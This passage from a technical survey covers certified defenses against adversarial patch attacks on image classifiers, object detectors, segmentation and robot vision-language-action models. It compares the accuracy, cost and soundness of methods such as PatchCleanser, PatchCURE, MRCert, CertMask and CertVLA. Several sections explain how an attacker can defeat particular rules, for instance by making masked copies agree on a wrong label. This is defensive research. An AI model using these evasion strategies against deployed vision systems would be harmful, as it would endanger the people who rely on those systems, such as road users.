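Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ guarantee a warning if a patch leads to a wrong label. PatchCensor and ViP guarantee one if a patch changes the label from the one the network gave the clean image. The two guarantees differ only when the network misclassifies the clean image.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a cliff warning sign that a network misreads as a sign lifting the speed limit. The clean sign may trigger a warning because the network gives its masked copies different labels. An attacker could remove the warning by adding a patch that makes the network give every copy the same wrong label as the sign. The sign's label has not changed, so the PatchCensor and ViP guarantee does not apply, but the stricter definition counts this as a successful attack. The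 one-mask rule offers little protection against it. Of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the researchers' network misclassified, only one had the true label on all its masked copies.

The changed-label definition is more practical because the check needs only the network's own prediction, not the true label. The proof is the same with F(x) in place of y. Li and colleagues state it for ViP in a general form that requires only that every allowed attack leave at least one copy unaffected. This form also covers two simultaneous patches if a mask can hide both. ViP treats opposite edges of the image as joined, so one square window can wrap around and cover two distant patches. For two 32-pixel patches, the window must be 10 tokens wide on a 14 by 14 grid, which hides about half the image.

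PatchCensor and ViP both use vision transformers. PatchCensor blocks attention to the masked tokens and needs no extra training, while ViP drops the tokens and uses the pretrained masked autoencoder described earlier. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues list 81.8% clean and 69.4% certified accuracy for PatchCensor, and 83.7% and 74.6% for ViP. PatchGuard++ had reached 60.9% and 39.0%. The comparison slightly favors PatchCensor because its clean accuracy, as Huang and colleagues define it, does not count false alarms as errors.

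### Certifying images whose masked copies disagree

If the network mislabels even one masked copy of a clean image, an attacker may be able to exploit the error. Zhou and colleagues show a German 50 km/h sign that the network classifies correctly, although it classifies some masked copies as 100 km/h. They added a patch that makes the network classify every masked copy as 100 km/h, so a one-mask detector does not detect the patch.

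Their system, HiCert, also uses the network's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold τ. HiCert warns if either of these holds:

- a masked copy has a different label from the received image
- a masked copy has the same label as the received image, but with confidence below τ

It certifies a clean image if every masked copy is either classified correctly, at any confidence, or misclassified with confidence below τ.

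Suppose a patched image gets a wrong label y′, and let m\* be the mask that hides the patch. The copy masked by m\* is identical to the clean image's copy, so it has the same label and confidence. If its label is not y′, the labels disagree and HiCert warns. If its label is y′, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ, and HiCert also warns. For example, suppose τ is 0.8 and the masked copies of the clean 50 km/h sign that are classified as 100 km/h have confidence of at most 0.7. An attacker can get every other copy classified as 100 km/h with high confidence, but if the copy that hides the patch is also classified as 100 km/h, its confidence is at most 0.7, so HiCert warns.

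PatchGuard++ uses confidence in the opposite way, ignoring disagreeing copies with low confidence. This reduces false alarms but also the number of images it can certify. HiCert accepts more false alarms to certify more images, as the figures for a 2% patch on ImageNet show. All four rows use the same network, which has 82.5% accuracy without a defense.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Certified, and no warning on the clean image | Correctly classified clean images with a warning |
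|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

With τ at 0.9, HiCert's certified accuracy is 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 points in ViP's published results. But at that setting HiCert warns about five out of six clean images that the network classifies correctly. With τ at 1, it would certify every image by warning about all of them. Certified accuracy alone is therefore not enough to rank detectors. McCoyd and colleagues counted an image as certified only if its clean version passed without a warning. By that definition, HiCert at τ = 0.9 would score 13.7%, far below the one-mask rule.

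At τ = 0.8, 97.5% of the answers HiCert gives without a warning are correct on clean images, compared with 91.3% for the one-mask rule. In an actual attack on ImageNet images, HiCert at this setting caught every harmful version for 94% of the images, while the one-mask rule did so for 67.2%. Zhou and colleagues have in mind uses such as checkpoints, where inspectors can look more closely at anything the system flags.

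### Why a test score does not cover the next image

All these certificates start from a clean test image with a known label and cover its patched versions. A system in use receives a single image without a label, and that image may already be patched. A certified accuracy of 69.3% is an estimate of how often an image from the same source would be safe from a silent attack, but it doesn't show which images are safe. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as statistical, meaning that a prediction is correct and robust with some probability over a distribution of images. An attacker can look for an image among the 30.7% without a certificate instead of drawing one at random.

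The lack of a warning doesn't certify the received image either, since the patched 50 km/h sign produces no warning. The user needs a certificate computed from the received image itself. *MRCert* builds on an argument by Yatsura and colleagues (2023). If an attacker turned a clean image x into x̂ by repainting one region, then repainting that region with the original pixels turns x̂ back into x, so x is one of the patched versions of x̂. If the system can prove that it gives the same answer for every patched version of x̂, it must also give that answer for x. The certificate then shows that the patch didn't change the label, but the label may still be wrong because the system also makes mistakes on clean images.

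Voting defenses can certify the image they receive by counting its votes and requiring the usual margin of more than 2Δ. *MRCert* calls a clean image round-trip certified if the system certifies it and all its patched versions with the same label. An attack can reduce the margin by 2Δ, and more than 2Δ must remain, so under this simple rule the clean image needs a margin of more than 4Δ. With 19-pixel strips and 224 votes, that is a margin of more than 200 votes for a 32-pixel patch and more than 136 for a 16-pixel patch. CrossCert's voting defense achieved round-trip certification for 12.1% of ImageNet images with the larger patch and 30.5% with the smaller one.

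### Why a patched image fails the two-mask check

PatchCleanser's test can also run on a received image if the network's own label replaces the unknown true one. The check then requires

F(x̂ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = F(x̂) for all pairs of masks

*MRCert* proves that if a clean image passes this check, no successfully patched version of it can pass. Let x be the clean image and x′ a patched version with a different label. Because x passes, all its masked copies have the label F(x). Under the mask m\* that hides the patch, x′ and x are identical, so F(x′ ⊙ m\*) = F(x). The check on x′ fails because it requires that copy to have the label F(x′), which differs from F(x).

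The argument is the same as in the detection proof, but here it hurts the defender. PatchCleanser still returns the right label for x′, but the user receives no certificate and can't tell this image from one that PatchCleanser got wrong. If x fails the check, a patched version might pass. The patched version's certificate would be valid in the sense above, because PatchCleanser would return the same label for x.

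Requiring agreement under more masks does not help, because the label of the copy under m\* would still differ from that of the patched image. MRCert therefore looks for a masked copy whose label is stable, instead of comparing every copy with the received image.

### MRCert's recovery cases

MRCert tries four cases in order and returns a label from the first that applies:

1. Every two-mask copy has the same label as the received image. Return that label.
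2. Some one-mask copy keeps its label under any two further masks. Return that copy's label.
3. Some two-mask copy keeps its label under any two further masks. Return that copy's label.
4. Otherwise, return the network's label for the received image.

Clean images should stop at case 1, images with one harmful patch at case 2, and images with two at case 3. MRCert assumes that the received image has at most one patch, but it has to consider two because certifying a patched image requires showing that one more patch could not change the answer.

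MRCert certifies the received image if either of these conditions holds:

- every three-mask copy has the same label as the received image
- some one-mask copy keeps its label under any three further masks

The three-mask condition is meant for clean images. Suppose a clean image satisfies it with label y, and someone adds a patch that the mask m\* hides. Every copy of the patched image masked by m\* and up to two other masks still has label y. If the patched image stops at case 1, its label matches that of the copy under m\*, so it is y. Otherwise, the copy under m\* qualifies for case 2. Any other copy that qualifies must keep its label when m\* is added, so its label is also y.

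If a clean image keeps its label under any four masks, its patched versions can be certified too. Let x have the label y under any four masks, and let x′ be x with a patch that the mask m\* hides. Under m\*, x′ and x are identical, so x′ keeps the label y under m\* and any three further masks, which meets the condition for a certificate. To check that the certificate is sound, add a second patch anywhere in x′ and let m₂ hide it. The copy under m\* and m₂ contains none of the attacker's pixels, and it keeps the label y under any two further masks. Cases 1, 2 and 3 all require a label that holds when m\* and m₂ are applied, so each can only return y. If neither Case 1 nor Case 2 applies, Case 3 does, because the copy under m\* and m₂ meets its condition.

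Checking every combination of up to four of PatchCleanser's 36 masks would mean classifying 66,711 copies of each image. MRCert saves computation by applying the masks inside a network taken from PatchCURE, which the next section explains. It certified the whole ImageNet validation set in 34 hours on one graphics card.

### What MRCert certifies on ImageNet

*MRCert* compares the system with PatchCURE, which uses the same network, and with CrossCert's voting defense.

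| Patch width | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

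MRCert keeps nearly all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower for the small patch and 13.9 points lower for the large one, because the clean image must pass with three masks instead of two. Round-trip certification fails entirely for 48-pixel patches. No image met the equivalent condition for PatchCURE, and the simple voting rule would need a margin of more than 264 votes when there are only 224.

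The researchers also attacked 500 random images with patches aimed at the undefended network. With 16-pixel patches, that network still classified 14.6% of the images correctly. Among the images it got wrong, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none, as the proof implies. The 35.1% is below the round-trip figure of 38.7% probably because it leaves out the images that withstood the attack, which tend to be easier to certify. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network misclassified every image, and MRCert certified 24.8%.

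PatchCURE still returned the right label more often on these patched images, with 67.6% correct to MRCert's 62.4% for the small patch and 62.2% to 49.0% for the large one. A user who only needs a label would do better with PatchCURE. MRCert is useful when a later step, such as a vehicle's decision to brake, depends on knowing which labels to trust.

MRCert's certificates assume that the received image is either clean or carries a single patch of at most the planned size. If it carries two, repainting one region no longer restores the clean image, so the certified label is no longer guaranteed to match the clean image's label. Case 3 may still recover the right label, but without a guarantee. *MRCert* sketches an extension to more patches and leaves its proof and implementation to future work.

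## PatchCURE, CertMask and the cost of masking

The masking defenses with the best certificates are slow. On one workstation graphics card, an undefended ViT-B classified 191.7 images per second, while PatchCleanser with the same kind of network classified 2.1. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues report that strong certified defenses need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. PatchGuard, Clipped BagNet and BagCert run their network once per image and reach 177 to 182 images per second, but their clean accuracy is 28 to 37 percentage points below PatchCleanser's and their certified accuracy is 35 to 54 points below.

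On an older graphics card, Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image for PatchCleanser with 36 masks and 79 milliseconds with four. But the four larger masks lowered certified accuracy by 18 points, and the network still had to run several times. Spreading the masked copies over several graphics cards reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation.

### Running the early layers once

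PatchCleanser repeats much of its computation because it runs the whole network on each masked copy of an image, even though the copies share most of their pixels. Running the early layers once and masking their output would take less computation, but this doesn't work with an ordinary transformer. Each token draws on all the others from the first layer on, so a patch may have changed every feature before the mask is applied.

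PatchCURE therefore splits the network in two. The early layers have small receptive fields, and the later layers keep their full view of the image. The system classifies an image in three steps:

1. Run the early layers once, which gives a grid of features.
2. Use PatchGuard's formula to find the largest block of features that a patch can affect, and build a covering mask set for blocks of that size.
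3. Carry out double masking on the feature grid, with the later layers as the classifier.

The proof needs little beyond PatchCleanser's theorem. A patch changes the feature grid only inside one such block, so its effect on the later layers is equivalent to a patch attack on a small image made of features. If those layers give the clean features the true label under every pair of masks, double masking returns that label whatever the patch contains.

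### A transformer that attends within groups

BagNet can supply the early layers, but a transformer gave better results. Xiang and colleagues divide ViT-B's 14 by 14 grid of tokens into groups and let each token attend only to tokens in its group. An attacker who changes one token can then affect only that group.

A 32-pixel patch can overlap three columns of 16-pixel tokens. If each group consists of two full columns, those three columns always belong to two groups, so the patch can affect four columns, or 56 of the 196 tokens. The table gives this count for each of the three group shapes in the experiments. The table's last two columns assume the smallest masks that hide every affected block.

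| Group of tokens | Receptive field in pixels | Tokens a 32-pixel patch can affect | Masks needed | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full columns | 32 by 224 | 56 | 6 | 57% |
| One full column | 16 by 224 | 42 | 12 | 43% |
| 2 by 2 square | 32 by 32 | 16 | 36 | 16% |

Full attention compares 19,110 pairs of tokens, while attention within two-column groups compares 2,646. In practice the smaller groups hardly change the speed, because the program has to rearrange the tokens in memory and give each group its own copy of the transformer's extra token. Two-column groups ran at 195.2 images per second and square groups at 166.7.

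Narrower views make the network less accurate. Without any defense, ViT-B labels 83.7% of ImageNet images correctly. Limiting attention to groups in all layers lowers this to 79.4% for two columns, 77.4% for one column and 72.7% for squares. All these networks started from masked-autoencoder weights, and Xiang and colleagues then trained them with random masks on the feature grid so that the later layers learned to handle missing features.

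### Moving the split

ViT-B has 12 attention layers, and the split can come after any of them. If all 12 use groups, only an average and a linear layer come after the split, and running them dozens of times takes almost no compute. If none do, the whole network runs on every masked copy, as in PatchCleanser. The table shows the ImageNet results for two-column groups and a 2% patch.

| Layers with groups, run once | Full-view layers, run for every mask | Images per second | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
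|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 189.9 | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| 11 | 1 | 109.0 | 79.1% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 77.2 | 79.8% | 46.2% |
| 9 | 3 | 58.4 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 6 | 34.4 | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 23.9 | 82.1% | 47.8% |
| 0 | 12 | 19.7 | 82.2% | 47.8% |

A simple formula reproduces these speeds. The top row is about 9.6 times as fast as the bottom row, so a full-view layer costs about as much as 9.6 layers with groups. With k layers before the split, the time per image should be proportional to

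k + 9.6 × (12 − k)

This predicts 60 images per second for k = 9 and 36 for k = 6, both close to the measurements. The factor is higher than six, the number of masks in the first round, probably because some images need a second round.

Adding the first full-view layer reduces speed more than any other step, by 43%, and raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points and certified accuracy by 1.7 points. Beyond six full-view layers, accuracy barely improves.

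Even in the bottom row, certified accuracy is 13 points below PatchCleanser's 61.1%, although the whole network has a full view of the image. The gap comes from the shape of the masks, since two masks of four columns each can hide more than half of the image. With masks for square groups and no early layers, PatchCURE reached 82.5% clean and 61.6% certified accuracy, but at 2.0 images per second. Squares lose this advantage when all 12 layers use them, because no feature then depends on more than a 32-pixel square. Certified accuracy falls to 46.8% and clean accuracy to 71.3%.

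At full speed, certified accuracy stays between 44% and 47% regardless of group shape. The gap to PatchCleanser widens on images where one small part determines the class. On house numbers, PatchCURE with two-column groups and six full-view layers certified 33.8% of images, while PatchCleanser certified 71.7% against a slightly larger patch.

Wide groups also fail sooner as patches grow. A patch 66 pixels wide can touch four of the seven two-column groups. Two masks that each cover four groups can hide the whole image, so two-column groups can certify almost nothing at this size. With square groups, part of the image stays visible. This matches the paper's experiments, in which the two-column version at full speed lost certified accuracy fastest.

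### Where the gain of 16 to 23 points comes from

PatchGuard was the best earlier defense that ran about as fast as an undefended model, with 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. The three full-speed transformer versions of PatchCURE score 16.7 to 23.7 points higher on clean accuracy and 18.2 to 21.1 points higher on certified accuracy.

These differences are between whole systems built several years apart. With BagNet-17, the network that PatchGuard used, PatchCURE gains 10.8 points of clean accuracy and 18.1 points of certified accuracy over PatchGuard. The clean gain comes from newer training, since BagNet-17 itself improved by the same 10.8 points. Switching to a transformer adds clean accuracy but hardly any certified accuracy, so the certified gain probably comes from newer training and double masking on the features.

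The paper also reports that PatchCURE is best at every speed. Its figures contain an exception, unless PatchCleanser counts as the version of PatchCURE without early layers. PatchCleanser with fewer masks ran at 12.5 images per second with 55.1% certified accuracy. PatchCURE with one-column masks and no early layers ran at 8.3 images per second with 53.8% certified accuracy, though its clean accuracy was half a percentage point higher.

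A defender who can accept slower inference can also enlarge the network instead of moving the split. ViT-L reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy with two-column groups in all 24 attention layers. It ran at 58.0 images per second, nearly the same speed as ViT-B with three full-view layers, which was at most one percentage point less accurate on either measure. ViT-L used more than twice as much memory, 1,203 megabytes compared with 516.

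The split also works for detection. The two-column version, which uses one mask per copy and warns on any disagreement, certified 64.7% of images at 196.8 images per second. ViP certified 74.6%, about ten points more, but the two-column version was about 80 times as fast as ViP's 2.5 images per second.

### CertMask's single round

*CertMask* (November 2025) aims to reduce computation by dropping the second round of masking. It reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy for a ViT-B against a 2% patch on ImageNet. The certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

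Its central idea is k-fold coverage, meaning that at least k masks completely hide each allowed patch, whereas PatchCleanser guarantees only one. Along one axis, a mask M pixels wide hides a patch p pixels wide if the patch's centre falls within a stretch M − p pixels long. Laying these stretches end to end covers every position once, much as PatchCleanser's masks do.

To cover each position k times, CertMask writes k as a product m × n and moves the masks in smaller steps:

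horizontal step = (M − p) / m

vertical step = (M − p) / n

Each patch centre then lies within the stretches of m masks horizontally and n masks vertically, which makes k masks in all. Masks that run over the edge of the image continue on the opposite side. For an image L pixels wide and high, the number of masks is

(mL / (M − p), rounded up) × (nL / (M − p), rounded up)

The experiments use k = 6 with m = 3 and n = 2, and 48-pixel masks for a 32-pixel patch. M − p is then 16, and the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

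By its own formula, CertMask needs 1,176 model runs for every image. PatchCleanser, with its 36 masks, usually needs 36 for a clean image and never more than 666. These counts undercut the claim of efficiency in *CertMask*, which stresses that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number.

Larger masks would reduce the count. With 120-pixel masks, the formula gives 48 for a 2% patch. But in the paper's test of mask sizes, certified accuracy fell from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks.

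PatchCleanser had also already described challenger masking, a method whose number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks. It keeps one masked copy of the image as the current candidate and repeatedly picks another copy with a different label, the challenger. It then applies both masks together and classifies the result. If the label matches the challenger's, the challenger becomes the candidate. Otherwise the challenger is eliminated. Each comparison eliminates one copy, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. For an image that passes the two-mask test, a copy whose mask hides the patch wins every comparison, because adding any second mask leaves its label unchanged.

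### Testing the vote

CertMask chooses a label from a single round of predictions. If all the predictions agree, it returns their label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that a successful patch changes every prediction except those for the k masked copies that hide it. Otherwise, it returns the most frequent label.

The attacker does not have to change every prediction, however. Suppose we apply 36 masks to an image of a dog, one at a time, and 6 of them completely hide the patch. The model labels those 6 masked copies "dog". The attacker can influence the predictions on the other 30, which show at least part of the patch.

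| Labels of the 30 copies that show the patch | "Dog" in total | "Cat" in total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 "cat" | 6 | 30 | "Dog", which appears exactly 6 times |
| 29 "cat", 1 "dog" | 7 | 29 | "Cat", by majority |
| 6 "cat", 24 "dog" | 30 | 6 | "Cat", which appears exactly 6 times |

The rule gives the right answer only in the top row. In the bottom row, the attacker changes just 6 of the 30 predictions to one wrong label, and the rule returns that label even though five out of six copies are classified as "dog".

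The outcome in the middle row would not require precise control by the attacker. In the published set-up, the masks next to those that hide the patch leave only a strip of it visible, at most eight pixels wide, which may well be too small to change the label. "Dog" would then appear more than k times, and the rule would return the majority label, which comes mostly from copies that show the whole patch. An ordinary strong patch could defeat the rule this way even if it was not designed to. No experiment has tested this on a real network, but a certificate has to exclude all such outcomes in advance.

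The theorems in *CertMask* don't exclude them. They establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks cover every position, and that repeating a single layout k times uses at most twice the minimum number of masks. They don't address the classifier's predictions or the vote. They also guarantee at least k covering masks, whereas the rule assumes exactly k. For example, two 48-pixel masks that start at columns 0 and 16 both hide a 32-pixel patch that starts at column 16, although the ranges of patch positions they cover share only that endpoint.

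The reported results point to the same gap. Against a 3% patch, certified accuracy was highest at k = 1 (78.6%) and fell to 74.0% at k = 6. But k = 1 should be the weakest setting, because the rule then returns any label that appears exactly once, so the attacker only has to change one copy while the others keep the true label.

Repeating the same masks six times gave the same 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy as k = 1. This is expected, because repeating a mask only duplicates its vote.

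### Why no other vote would repair it

A check that applies one mask to each copy can prove at most that the network labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly. A small example shows that no voting rule can turn this into a guarantee of the right label.

Suppose two pictures, A and B, are identical except at two spots too far apart for one mask to cover both. Both spots show a dog's face in A and a cat's face in B. The network classifies a picture by whichever faces are visible, so it labels A "dog" and B "cat" under any single mask, and both pictures pass the check.

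Suppose a picture has a dog on the left and a cat on the right. An attacker can produce it from A by repainting the right spot, and from B by repainting the left one. A guarantee for both A and B would require the system to answer both "dog" and "cat" for the same input.

PatchCleanser's test avoids this contradiction. Placing one mask on each spot makes A and B the same image. The network cannot give that image both labels, so at least one of A and B fails the test and gets no certificate.

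Certified detection requires the network to predict the correct label under each mask applied alone, and it permits a warning when the masked copies disagree. CertMask's 75.5% is close to the detection results for the same patch size, 74.3% for Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks and 74.6% for ViP. It is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, the share of images guaranteed the correct label, unless a further condition on the network's predictions makes the vote sound. The same caveat applies to the 96.4% on CIFAR-10 in the earlier comparison with interval bounds.

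The conference version of *CertMask*, from March 2026, gives no such condition. It keeps the voting rule and the 75.5% figure, and links to an extended version but no code. Later work has not adopted the single round. In October 2026, *MRCert* still treated PatchCURE as the state of the art for masking defenses that recover the label. A month later, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* still certified signs by checking every pair of masks.

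## Certified defenses for objects, pixels and robot actions

The certificates so far protect a single label for the whole image. Many vision systems instead return a list of the objects in the image, a box around each one, a class for every pixel, or the next movements of a robot arm. An attacker can spoil part of such an output and leave the rest alone, so a certificate has to specify which part it protects.

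### Several labels for one image

A multi-label classifier outputs yes or no for each class on a list. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each output as a separate two-way classification and defends it with an existing single-label method, which in the experiments was PatchCleanser's double masking. The network scores all classes in one run, so the classes can share the masked copies of the image. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes, the median image took 5.7 seconds with 36 masks, about four times as long as defending a single class.

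A patch can make the classifier miss a class that is present or report one that is absent. PatchDEMUX therefore counts the present classes with a proof (TP), the present classes without one (FN) and the absent classes without one (FP), and assumes that the attacker succeeds on every class without a proof:

certified recall = TP / (TP + FN)

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a photo shows three of the 80 classes, and the proof succeeds for two of them but fails for four of the 77 absent ones. Certified recall is then 2/3 and certified precision is 2/6. Because most classes are absent, failures on a small fraction of them can outnumber the successes on the classes that are present.

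These counts assume the attacker can exploit every weakness at once, which a single patch may be unable to do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people, where certification fails for all three classes. The dog and the bicycle are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people only to one near the top. No position threatens all three, so at least one class is safe and certified recall is 1/3 instead of 0. PatchDEMUX finds the vulnerable positions with PatchCleanser's test. If every pair of masks that includes a given mask yields the right answer, no patch covered by that mask can change the answer. PatchDEMUX counts the classes that fail this test for each mask and uses the highest count.

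The classifier's score threshold trades recall against precision, so the paper reports average precision, calculated here as the mean precision over recall levels from 25% upwards. On MS-COCO with a 2% patch, the defense lowered clean average precision from 91.1% to 85.3%. Certified average precision was 41.8%, or 44.9% after taking the patch's position into account. At 50% certified recall, certified precision was 56.0%. On PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 classes, average precision was 92.6% clean and 56.0% certified.

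### What a certified box promises

An object detector returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches that hide an object, for instance by making a car's detector miss a pedestrian. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, blanking out a different side each time, which makes 120 masked images. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masked images contains none of the attacker's pixels. ObjectSeeker therefore needs no assumption about the patch's size or shape to run, but it does need one to compute a certificate.

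Merging the results is harder, because one motorbike can produce a partial box in many of the halves. ObjectSeeker drops a partial box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It groups the remaining partial boxes and merges each group into one. But the attacker can influence the full image's boxes and might plant one there to absorb a good partial box. The proof limits the damage. If a partial box b disappears in this way, the box that absorbed it must cover more than the following share of the object:

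(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside the object) / area of the object

Suppose an object has 10,000 pixels and a partial box has 5,000, of which 1,000 lie outside the object. The absorbing box contains more than 3,000 of the partial box's pixels. At most 1,000 of those lie outside the object, so the absorbing box covers more than 2,000 of the object's pixels, or more than 20%.

For a certified object, the output always contains at least one box with the right class that covers more than a share T of the object. In the main experiments T is 0, so any overlap is enough. A box around the entire image would satisfy the guarantee, and a patch may still create boxes for objects that do not exist. Xiang and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which requires the overlap to be at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. It certified about 50% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, but only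 against patches far from the object.

The patch's position also matters a great deal in the main results. On PASCAL VOC, with a detector that finds 80% of objects in clean images and a patch covering 1% of the pixels, ObjectSeeker certified 68.0% of objects against distant patches, 55.2% against nearby ones and 22.5% against patches on the object itself. On MS-COCO, at 60% clean recall, the figures were 34.9%, 24.8% and 11.7%. The last figure for each dataset is also the share certified when the patch can be anywhere. Clean average precision fell by about one point.

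Masking defenses need combinations of masks to handle several patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that ObjectSeeker lost less accuracy than other defenses as the number of patches rose from one to three, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with that number. Two heuristic defenses, PAD and NutNet, kept average precision above 80% throughout and did better than the certified ones, though only against the attack in the benchmark.

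### Filling in the picture before voting on pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel. Masking causes a new problem here because the system must also label the hidden pixels. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) solve this with Demasked Smoothing, in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. An inpainting network reconstructs the hidden regions from the visible ones, and an ordinary segmentation network then labels the completed image.

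For certified recovery, Yatsura and colleagues divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and make five masked copies. The first copy shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each column is visible in only one copy. A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. Each pixel receives the majority label. Under the voting rule from Levine and Feizi's defense, that label needs a lead of more than 2 × 2 = 4 votes to be certified, so all five copies must agree. The guarantee includes patches that cover the pixel itself, in which case the system must correctly label what is behind the patch.

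Each copy hides about four fifths of the image, which lowers accuracy. Mean IoU, the usual measure, divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over classes. On ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes, mean IoU fell from 53.1% to 24.9%. Against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, 46.2% of pixels were both correct and certified.

Detection needs only one unaffected copy, so each mask can hide a single column. The system keeps the segmentation of the original image and raises an alert at every pixel where the copies' segmentations differ. For a 1% patch, it certified 63.6% of pixels and raised false alerts on 20.0% of the correctly labelled ones.

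The share of certified pixels makes these results look better than they are because large regions dominate it. The recovery certificate covered 13.0% of a class's area when averaged over all classes, but 41.3% for classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the image, such as sky and road. Yatsura and colleagues also replaced their spaced columns with the single contiguous strips of Levine and Feizi, still using inpainting. The certified share fell only from 47.1% to 45.0%, but mean IoU fell from 19.1% to 9.1%. Some of the loss on small objects is unavoidable, since a patch can cover them completely.

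### When the answer is a movement

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a chunk, which is a short series of time steps with several numbers each that set how a robot arm moves. The robot executes the first few steps, takes new pictures and queries the model again. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) adapted double masking to these models. In its threat model, the attacker may repaint any connected region that fits inside a square of a given size in each camera view, and the region may move between queries. This also covers an object with an adversarial surface texture if its visible part fits in the square.

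PatchCleanser accepts a masked copy if adding any second mask leaves its label unchanged. Robot action chunks consist of continuous numbers, so two of them seldom match exactly, even when both would make the robot pick up the same cup. A test for exact agreement would therefore reject nearly every query. One fixed tolerance for all masks would also work badly, because hiding the cup can change the movement far more than hiding a bare corner of the table.

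CertVLA therefore measures how much each pair of masks changes the action when there is no attack. Let B be the chunk that the model returns under mask i, called the anchor, and A the chunk after adding a second mask j. Their distance is

d(A, B) = average of |A − B| / (largest possible change from B)

where the average runs over all the numbers in the executed steps. For each ordered pair of masks, Lu and colleagues record the 95th percentile of this distance over unattacked episodes and call it Q(i, j). The two chunks agree if

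d(A, B) ≤ τ × Q(i, j)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The threshold τ is the same for all pairs.

Suppose the output is a single number between −1 and 1, with an anchor value of 0.2 and τ = 1.5. The largest possible change is 1.2, so if the second mask moves the value to 0.5, the distance is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. For a pair of masks over the bare table with Q = 0.04, the limit is 0.06 and this change fails the test. For a pair that hides the cup with Q = 0.2, the limit is 0.3 and the same change passes. The test allows the largest changes where the masks hide what matters most to the task, so the guarantee is weakest there.

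A second set of unattacked episodes determines τ. Each episode gets the score

S = max over queries, min over anchors, max over second masks of d / Q

which is the smallest τ at which every query has at least one anchor that agrees with all its second masks. Lu and colleagues choose τ from the ranked scores so that a new clean episode passes with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.5, so the calibration promises only that half of clean episodes pass. A smaller α would let more of them through but allow larger deviations.

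During operation, the robot executes the first anchor that agrees with all its second masks. One of those masks hides the whole patch, so under it the model returns the same chunk it would have returned without an attack. The anchor is within the tolerance of that chunk, so the patch cannot have moved the action further than that, even if the anchor's own image still shows the patch. If no anchor passes, the robot executes the one with the lowest score so far and marks the query as uncertified.

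This check runs on the images the robot receives, as *MRCert*'s does, and needs no correct answer for comparison. As a result, CertVLA's certified rate is only the share of test episodes that passed under the attacks in the experiment. Another attack could make more queries fail the check, so this rate, unlike PatchCleanser's, is not a lower bound.

### From one action to a whole task

A certificate for one chunk does not cover the next, because the robot's movement changes what the cameras see. CertVLA certifies an episode only if every query passes. Even then, each comparison uses the clean prediction for the state the robot has reached, which may differ from the state it would have reached without the attack. If an attack could push the gripper 5 millimetres off course in every chunk, the error could reach 5 centimetres after ten certified chunks.

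Lu and colleagues need a further condition, dual-mask rollout correctness, to show that consistent actions lead to a completed task. It requires the task to succeed in every run whose chunks all stay within the tolerance of some clean two-mask prediction. If the condition holds, every certified episode succeeds. In their tests, the models still performed well with random masks, which supports the condition but cannot establish it for all possible runs.

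The simulated experiments used LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, with ten tasks in each of four suites. The suites cover spatial relations, different objects, different goals, and long tasks with several stages. The table shows averages over the suites for four models. "Certified" counts episodes that succeeded and passed the check at every query.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
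|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
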